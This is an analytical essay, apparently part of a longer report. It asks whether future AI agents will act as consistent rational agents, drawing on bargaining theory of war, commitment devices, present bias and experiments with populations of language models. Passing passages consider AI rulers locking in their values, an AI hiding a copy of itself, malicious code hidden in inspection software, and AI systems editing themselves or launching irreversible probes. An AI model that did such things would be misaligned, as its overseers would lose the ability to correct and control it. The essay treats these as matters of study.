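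Patient members dominate a group's plans for the distant future, so the group plans to be more patient later than it turns out to be. Suppose one member values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's, another at 50%, and the group averages their valuations. The group values next year's benefits at 70% of this year's, but it values year eleven's at about 90% of year ten's, because the impatient member hardly cares about either. When year ten arrives, the group averages again and values the following year's benefits at 70% of that year's, instead of the 90% it had planned.

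Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of a group. Three quarters showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. The theorem may matter for single agents too, because a decision-maker with several competing "personalities" has the same problem as a committee. An AI system with drives that discount the future at different rates could therefore make plans it later abandons, even if each drive is time consistent.

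*Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which requires the best plan at one date to remain best later, from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when all the dates shift together. An individual with a constant discount rate satisfies both. A group whose members discount at different rates can be time consistent without being time invariant if it always judges plans from its founding date. But by year ten, the patient member's wishes would count about 357 times as much as the impatient member's, because (0.9/0.5)^10 ≈ 357. The impatient member would then have good reason to demand a new agreement, so the group also needs a way to enforce the original one.

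### Why rational states fight

States that cannot vote or merge can still bargain, and a bargain that everyone keeps could make them behave like one agent for some purposes. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, made such a bargain in the 1970s. As Assadi recounts, they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot every day. They monitored one another without an outside authority. Governments made a similar bargain on a much larger scale to protect the ozone layer.

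War is the clearest case of failure, because it destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would choose it. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100 coins, the first has a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost each of them 10 coins. The first can expect 50 coins from war and the second 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. This range is as wide as their combined costs, so more destructive wars should be easier to avoid.

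Private information can eliminate this range. If the second state secretly has a weapon that cuts the first state's chance of winning to 35%, it expects 55 coins from war and will concede at most 45, while the first still insists on at least 50. The second could announce its weapon, but a state without one would have reason to make the same claim. Proving that the weapon exists might also help the first state build a defence against it.

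The other obstacle is a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot convince others that it will keep an agreement once circumstances change. In Assadi's example, both countries agree that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, but the weaker fears that the stronger will use 60% of the disputed resources to grow stronger still and then demand more. Suppose those resources would raise the stronger country's chance of winning to 80%. The weaker country could then expect only 10 coins from war, so the stronger could demand up to 90. If the weaker country expects this to happen soon, it does better to fight now and expect 30, even though both countries would prefer a lasting 60/40 division.

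Some disputes are also over things that are hard to divide, such as a throne. Assadi notes that states could settle these by a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war. But the loser would have to accept the result, which is another commitment problem.

Rapid changes in power make commitment harder. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to a race for superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. A state on the verge of overwhelming power can promise to share the benefits, but its rivals may have no way to punish it if it later breaks that promise. The argument is strongest if rivals expect a sudden and decisive lead, because they have less reason to risk war if they expect to catch up.

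Technology could help with both problems. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that such methods might one day let a country prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing where its weapons are. States could also place money in escrow, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. In the example above, the favoured country could gain up to 30 coins by breaking the 60/40 agreement, so a deposit of more than 30 would remove the temptation. The deposit would have to stay out of that country's reach even after the country had grown stronger.

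### Whether AI systems could bind themselves

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve these problems almost completely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Assadi quotes, wrote in 2022 that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". Such agents might modify themselves so they could not break a promise, then show one another their code as proof. If this works well, competition would not force AI-run states into an outcome they all disliked.

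In a simple version from game theory, two states let computer programs decide whether to introduce night shifts, and each program can read the other. Both states submit the instruction "keep the factories closed at night if the other program is identical to this one, and open them otherwise", so the factories stay closed at night. If one state submitted a different program, its rival would open its factories too, so neither gains by changing. The agreement is fragile because one extra space in either program would end it, but later versions let programs cooperate if they can prove how the other will behave.

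These results assume that each side can understand the code it reads and knows that the other side will run it. Assadi doubts the first assumption because, if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to understand, or to modify at will, than human brains are for people. He allows that AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that they can cooperate. But they would have to accept any resulting loss of performance, and a system that could hide a copy of itself elsewhere would still be hard to trust.

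Two AI systems could instead build a "treaty bot", a robot that enforces their agreement, but they would then have to trust a machine that an adversary had helped to design. Assadi argues that this trust can't be taken for granted, citing the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In 2015 the task was to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that would confirm fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed during an inspection, so an object with very little fissile material could pass. Stricter programming languages with formal proofs might have blocked this trick, but the parties could still misunderstand what they had proved.

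A full merger would replace both AIs with a successor that pursued a combination of their goals. Harsanyi's weighted sum is an obvious way to combine them, but it can produce deals that one side would refuse. Suppose one AI wants cities, the other wants wilderness, and each values all 100 regions equally. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, every region is worth more as a city, so the successor would build 100 cities. The second AI would do better by fighting. A lottery with a 60% chance of a successor that wants only cities, and a 40% chance of one that wants only wilderness, would give each side a reasonable chance of getting what it wants, as long as neither could interfere with the draw. If each extra region mattered less than the last, a weighted sum could also divide the land.

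The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict, as it did among the committed fighters whom selection favoured. Suppose two AI systems each commit, before seeing the other's commitment, to rejecting anything less than 70% of the land. They will fight even if both are then perfectly honest about their commitments.

Mergers also require the parties to know what they want, and an AI with circular preferences may object to every consistent successor. The case for merging is therefore most convincing for systems that are close to rational agents, can inspect one another and have similar beliefs. The case is still theoretical, and Assadi considers extreme confidence premature because future technology might favour deception over transparency.

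### Conventions among copies of one model

Experiments with current AI systems test whether groups of language models settle on common behaviour, which is a more modest question. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) usually used 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies tried to pick the same letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

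With each of the four models the researchers tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, the whole group eventually agreed on one letter. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference at the start. For example, when copies of Llama 3.1 70B could choose only Q or M, they initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

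The bias came from how the model reacted to its history. A copy that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, returned to M about 85% of the time. A copy that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Asking a copy with no history to choose a letter could not reveal this asymmetry. Once M became slightly more common, copies succeeded with it more often and kept using it.

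The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn a convention, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. Some groups that look unanimous may therefore follow a very small minority if it never gives way.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its expected outcome, agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned responded as if they were playing against one opponent. Sticking with the first successful letter would be sensible against one opponent but would prevent a whole population from agreeing. Groups of Llama 3.1 also sometimes abandoned an established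 letter without any committed minority. These findings are a good defence of the claim that interaction created the bias, but the game is an easy test of collective action because every copy benefits from agreement and no letter is worth more than another.

A later study of a similar game, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that interaction could strengthen a model's existing bias, create a new one or override the original. The effect of group size on the dynamics was non-linear and varied by model. A developer who tested ten copies could therefore misjudge how a thousand would behave.

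### Cooperation at a cost

Agreement is harder if each agent can gain by leaving others to contribute. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 copies of a language model play a donation game. Each copy started with 10 units and took turns as donor and recipient for 12 rounds. The recipient received twice what the donor gave up. No two copies met twice, so a donor could expect a reward only if others learned of its generosity and responded to it. The half with the most units survived to the next generation, and new copies read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

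After ten generations, the results differed sharply between models. Donations by GPT-4o copies declined, and all five of its groups became poorer. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes improved and then collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of its five groups. Those three started with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the two that failed started with 44% and 47%. Five groups are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern suggests that small early differences can affect whether a group learns to cooperate.

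Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up units to punish recipients. Claude punished in only 0.06% of encounters and did somewhat better with the option than without it. Gemini punished in about 14% and ended up with far fewer units. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The more lasting lesson is that copies of one model do not automatically act as one agent. The copies of GPT-4o shared the same training and the same instructions to maximise their own units, yet like the ministers with their night shifts, they missed the large gains that mutual generosity would have brought them.

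### Groups that overrule their members

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested how a group's current opinion affects its members. They used nine AI models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In the main experiments, each group had 50 copies of one model. At each step, a randomly chosen copy saw what all the others supported and chose a side. It did not remember earlier steps or see its own previous opinion.

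Let m be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second. The probability that a copy chooses the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where β measures conformity and h measures the model's own leaning. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, a copy chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports the second, so that m is −0.8, it chooses the first only about 6% of the time. The group can then remain almost unanimous for the opinion its members lean against. With this β, a majority can trap the group in this way as long as the size of the leaning is below about 0.27.

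When a group started evenly divided, the model Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the copies started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always settled on renewables, even when the starting split strongly favoured fossil fuels. The equation implied that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, around 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the OpenAI model.

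Temporary pressure could have lasting effects. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 copies that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, then removed them. The remaining copies kept the new opinion, although none of them could remember the added copies. In the energy example, even 225 copies with a fixed opinion changed the group only temporarily. For some opinions, added copies numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change it permanently.

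The experiment probably overstates how much agents would conform in practical work. The copies saw a list of opinions with no arguments, and the researchers turned off or minimised the models' reasoning. An agent that has to book a flight or repair a program gets evidence from the world as well as from its peers. In the experiment, "misalignment" means only that a group settled on the opposite of the opinion it would reach after an even start, and the even-start opinion may or may not be the one people would want.

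A forecaster who saw 50 copies agree might reasonably model them as one agent with a clear preference. That model would predict the group's next answer well, but it could fail badly for a second group with identical members and a different history. To predict what both groups would do, the forecaster would need to know how each one started and who had joined it since.

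## How a future of inconsistent artificial agents would differ

Inconsistent agents can fail to get what they want even when nobody opposes them. An agent that keeps postponing its plans ends up poorer than it intended, and one with circular preferences may end up with whichever option its advisers propose last. Economists built most of the relevant models to describe people and households, and nobody has tested whether they apply to artificial agents over centuries.

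### Present bias

An agent with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose an AI system values today's costs and benefits in full and all later ones at half. On Monday it considers paying 10 on Tuesday to receive 16 on Wednesday. Both dates are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 3, and the system adopts it. On Tuesday the payment counts in full and only the reward is halved, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 16 − 10 = −2, and the system refuses to pay, although it has learned nothing new.

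The economist Strotz (1956) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that agents who discount things by how far in the future they are reliably keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate. Preferences about calendar dates don't make agents abandon their plans. For example, someone who values champagne more on their birthday can plan for it a year ahead and still want it when the day comes.

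Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced a simple formula for present bias between generations. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single consumer, whose utility is

U = u(c_0) + β[δ u(c_1) + δ² u(c_2) + …],

where c_t is consumption t periods from now, δ is ordinary patience and β is the extra discount on everything that is not immediate. With β = 1, the agent is time consistent. The system that refused to pay on Tuesday has β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

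### Saving

Suppose two agents get the same return on their wealth and value consumption by its logarithm. Both have δ = 0.95, but the first has β = 1 and the second has β = 0.5. The share of wealth that each saves is

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ),

which is 95% a year for the consistent agent and about 90.5% for the biased one. The biased agent always plans to save 95% from next year on, and then makes the same exception again. After a century the consistent agent is about 130 times as rich.

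The damage is smaller in Laibson's own model. If consumers cannot bind themselves, the capital stock falls from 3 years' output to 2.7 with β = 0.6, and to 1.81 with β = 0.2. But his economy grows at 2% a year in the long run however much people save, so present bias lowers the level of wealth without changing its long-run growth rate. Present bias would probably do far more harm to agents that grow by reinvesting, such as settlers who use each star system's resources to build more ships.

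The opposite bias is also possible. Strotz notes that someone who gives extra weight to the future could become a miser, always saving for a purchase and postponing it. Eudaimonians with this bias would keep up with the Locusts but never create the happy lives.

A forecaster might not notice present bias from saving alone, because the agent that saves 90.5% every year behaves exactly like a consistent but less patient agent with a δ of about 0.905. Similarly, Arrow (1995) argues in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* that if each generation favours itself but treats all later ones equally, their combined decisions can look roughly like those of one planner with a constant discount rate. A rational-agent model could then predict saving quite well, but not that the agents would pay someone to restrict their own future choices.

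### Slow projects

The harm is easier to see in long projects, because an agent can abandon them halfway. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives an example in which an agent with β = 0.5 can earn a reward of 7 by putting in 1 unit of effort now and 4 in the next stage. At the start, the total effort looks like 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the reward looks like 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so the agent begins. At the second stage, the remaining effort is 4 and the reward still looks like only 3.5, so the agent gives up and its earlier effort is wasted.

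Postponement can be much more expensive. Suppose repairing a dyke costs 1 this year, and the cost rises by 50% for each year of delay. An agent with β = 0.5 counts next year's cost of 1.5 as only 0.75, so it waits, and it makes the same choice each year. If it must make the repair within twenty years, it pays about 3,325. Kleinberg and Oren prove that waste can grow exponentially with the size of a task only if the task contains a long series of such chances to postpone.

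A bias that varies at random may do less harm. Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of being unbiased each year, and repairs the dyke the first time this happens. If the cost of repair rises by 5% a year, the expected cost never exceeds about 1.8 times the initial cost, however long the agent can wait. If it rises by 50% a year, the expected cost still grows exponentially with the permitted delay. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) gives conditions on the distribution of the bias that determine which of these patterns occurs in the worst case.

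### Commitment devices

An agent that foresees its own change of mind can try to prevent it. On Monday, the system that wants 16 on Wednesday could put down a deposit of 3 that it loses immediately if it doesn't pay the 10 on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, refusing would lose it 3 and paying looks like a loss of 2, so it pays. Strotz calls this precommitment. An agent that cannot bind itself can only choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, which he calls consistent planning.

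Many ordinary assets work as commitment devices. Laibson reports that over two thirds of American households' domestic assets in 1994, including houses and pension funds, were hard to turn into cash quickly. Deadlines have a similar effect. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 0.5 who has three weeks to complete two projects for a reward of 16 at the end. She puts off both until the last week, when doing them together takes 9 units of effort and she values the reward at only 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes both.

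However, new technology can destroy commitment devices. Laibson suggests that easier credit may have reduced saving in the United States by letting people borrow immediately against assets they had meant to leave alone. In his model, a consumer with β = 0.6 would need a one-off payment of 9% of annual output to accept instant credit. AI systems that could rewrite contracts or their own instructions within seconds might face the same problem on a larger scale.

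Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were less uncertain. An AI system that commits to settling a galaxy in a particular way also gives up the chance to respond to what it discovers there.

### What present bias does to lock-in

Lock-in needs maintenance, such as inspections to check that new AI enforcers still have the original goals. If an inspection costs 10 today and prevents losses worth 16 tomorrow, a strongly present-biased regime will schedule it for next week, then cancel it when the day comes. The system of stored copies and regular comparisons could therefore fail through neglect, even without a rebellion or an error in the copies.

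Present bias also gives a ruler more reason to want lock-in, because it cannot trust its future self. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) point out that later policies can undo the effects of current ones. Strotz imagines a family in which the oldest living brother controls the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies. The current head may put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or give his favourites extra while he still can.

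AI rulers that each favoured their own period would have the same two temptations. The first ruler able to bind its successors could decide a great deal, and the result would depend on when it acted. A consistent ruler would choose the same rules this year or next unless it learned something new, so the date would matter less.

### Who sets the agenda

Suppose an AI system that governs a planet prefers farms to forests, cities to farms, and forests to cities. An adviser who wants cities can wait until farms cover the planet, propose cities, and then propose nothing else. From any starting point, an adviser can get any of the three results with at most two proposals, and the system will willingly approve each one.

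If rival advisers take turns, the planet keeps changing and every conversion uses up resources. Advisers would gain most from controlling which proposals reach the ruler, or which one comes last before an irreversible decision. An adviser with this control could also use it to propose rules about who may make proposals. This is an inference from the structure of circular preferences, and it implies that a forecaster should learn what the advisers want, since the ruler's preferences show only what it will accept.

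If agents' preferences change with the wording of a question, whoever drafts it has similar power, and consulting more copies can increase that power. Suppose each copy of an AI system approves a project 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. If 101 copies vote independently, the majority approves it about 98% of the time under the first wording and 2% under the second. With a single copy, the drafter would be much less sure of the result. Asking the question both ways would remove much of the drafter's advantage, unless the drafter also controls how often each version appears.

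### Starting points and unranked options

Incomplete preferences can preserve accidents of history. Suppose an AI system scores a planet for beauty and for population but has no way to trade one against the other. It changes the planet only if neither score falls and at least one rises. The planet starts with 4 for beauty and 4 for population, and two plans are on offer:

- Plan X would give 8 for beauty and 5 for population.
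- Plan Y would give 5 for beauty and 9 for population.

The system accepts whichever of X and Y it is offered first and refuses the other. If it already has X, it refuses Y because beauty would fall. A consistent agent that added the scores would end up with Y in either order. The system's choice also depends on the starting point, since on a planet that began with scores of 7 and 3, it would refuse Y even if it had never been offered X.

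Because the system has little reason to fill this gap in its preferences, the early choice could last without guards or a constitution. Adding more considerations would make the system even less likely to change course. If a new plan has an even chance of improving each of ten independent scores, it has only about a one in a thousand chance of improving all ten.

But incomplete preferences do not always lead to inertia. Another agent with the same incomplete preferences might accept any offer that it doesn't rank below what it has. It could then switch back and forth between X and Y for as long as someone kept making offers. A forecaster would therefore need to know both which options the agent leaves unranked and what it does when it has no preference.

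### When differences between copies cancel

Copies of one AI system can also behave differently by chance. In one of the examples from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Averaging can cancel such differences if the copies err independently, but it cannot remove an error they share. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then n copies are worth

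n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents built on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By this formula, even a million would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

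Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have been in their training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, based on how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

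Shared errors can be harmful even if each user is satisfied. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker who adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisy but independent judgements would.

Independent errors are dangerous when a single action cannot be undone. Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting an irreversible disaster. The chance that at least one copy starts one is about 10% a year and 63% over a decade. Requiring a second copy to approve each irreversible action would cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 100,000, but only if the two copies' errors were independent.

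Differences between copies matter to selection only if later copies inherit them. Suppose copies spend an average of 50% of their resources on growth, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a company makes new copies from the tenth that spend the most. If the differences come from fresh randomness in each run, the next generation averages 50% again. If the copies record their habits in notes that their successors follow exactly, the average rises to about 59%. If successors adopt only a fifth of the difference, the average rises to about 52% and could keep rising in later generations. The hedge-fund agents that continued an earlier agent's drift suggest that written records can transmit habits this way.

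### Agreements and the four worlds

An agreement between present-biased agents can fail even if both sides sign it sincerely. Suppose each side gets 2 a year while both keep it. If one cheats, it gets 4 that year, and both get 1 a year after that. Cheating therefore gains 2 now and loses 1 in every later year. If each side values every year at 70% of the one before, these losses are worth 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, so a consistent agent keeps the agreement. A biased agent with β = 0.5 also halves the value of everything after the current year, so it values the losses at only 1.17 and cheats when the time comes. A year in advance, it would have halved both the gain and the losses and still preferred to keep the agreement, so its promise was sincere. A deposit that it forfeited immediately on cheating could make the agreement hold.

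The entries in the comparison below are inferences from these examples and the earlier arguments about competition and bargaining, not findings. "Inconsistent" describes preferences that are time-inconsistent, circular or dependent on wording. It excludes incomplete preferences because they have different effects.

| World | Are plans carried out? | Do agreements hold? | Do values persist? | Which model predicts best? |
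|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent agent | Yes, unless it learns something new or makes a mistake | It has no rivals to bargain with and keeps promises to subjects while they serve its aims | Yes, if copying and enforcement work | Rational agent |
| One inconsistent agent | Mainly those it has bound itself to | Its promises may fail when it has to pay | Those it locks in may last, while advisers can change the rest | Institutions, especially control of the agenda |
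| Many consistent agents | Each pursues its own, as far as rivals allow | Yes, where both sides can verify them and cheating does not pay | Often, unless some values have a lasting competitive advantage | Rational agents who bargain, with selection over longer periods |
| Many inconsistent agents | Often not, though agents that bind themselves do better | Mostly where penalties are immediate | Mainly those that help their holders spread, or that institutions protect | Selection and institutions |

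Inconsistency could last longest if a single agent rules. Among many agents, those that save too little end up with a smaller share of resources than more patient rivals, as they do in markets. A ruler without rivals can waste half its resources and stay in power, and its advisers may want to preserve the inconsistencies that give them influence.

Inconsistent agents can also be predictable. Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a set of stages connected by possible steps. They show that the number of different routes naive agents take through a task is at most the number of possible steps, however much the agents vary in present bias. A forecaster who knew the task could list these routes without knowing exactly how biased each agent was.

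### Whether the difference would be temporary

AI systems that can edit themselves might remove their inconsistencies before most of these effects build up, much as Omohundro expected. If the agent that saved 90.5% of its wealth fixed its saving rate at 95% after the first year, it would stay only about 5% poorer than the consistent agent. If every advanced system did something similar in its first year, rational-agent models might describe the next million years well.

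Some agents may behave consistently without editing their preferences. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies people whose tastes change but who never revise their plans. Strotz thought that parents and social pressure teach most people to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. He added that some people still have their original preferences, which show in occasional binges and extravagances. Developers who train an AI system to behave consistently could likewise change its usual behaviour without removing its underlying bias.

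The argument for early repair holds only if the agent does not postpone the repair. Suppose an agent loses 10 units of utility when it edits itself, and 1 unit the day after each day it delays. An agent with β = 0.5 compares a loss of 10 today with 0.5 × (10 + 1) = 5.5 for waiting until tomorrow, so it waits. It faces the same choice every day, and after a thousand days it has lost 1,000 units to avoid losing 10. It could escape by scheduling an edit for tomorrow that it cannot cancel, if scheduling uses almost no utility.

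The agent also has to notice its inconsistencies, understand its own design well enough to change it safely, and have permission to do so. Developers currently control most changes to AI systems, and they may prefer a system that changes its answer when they rephrase an instruction. The agent has to repair its inconsistencies before it makes any irreversible decision. A system that launches probes in its first year and becomes consistent in its second may be unable to recall them.

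Even an early and successful repair could have permanent effects, because present bias, like circular preferences, can be repaired in more than one way. In Strotz's solution, an agent that cannot bind itself comes to discount all delays at the rate it first applied to the immediate future. If the agent originally values a benefit r that is t months away at r/(1 + 0.1t), that rate is 10% a month. The original agent values a benefit ten years away at about a thirteenth of its size, but the repaired agent values it at about six millionths, so it would have hardly any reason to settle a galaxy. An agent that instead adopted the low rate it applies to distant dates might devote nearly everything to settlement. Strotz himself asked why the immediate rate should be the right one to adopt. Either agent would be consistent afterwards and would normally protect the rate it had chosen.
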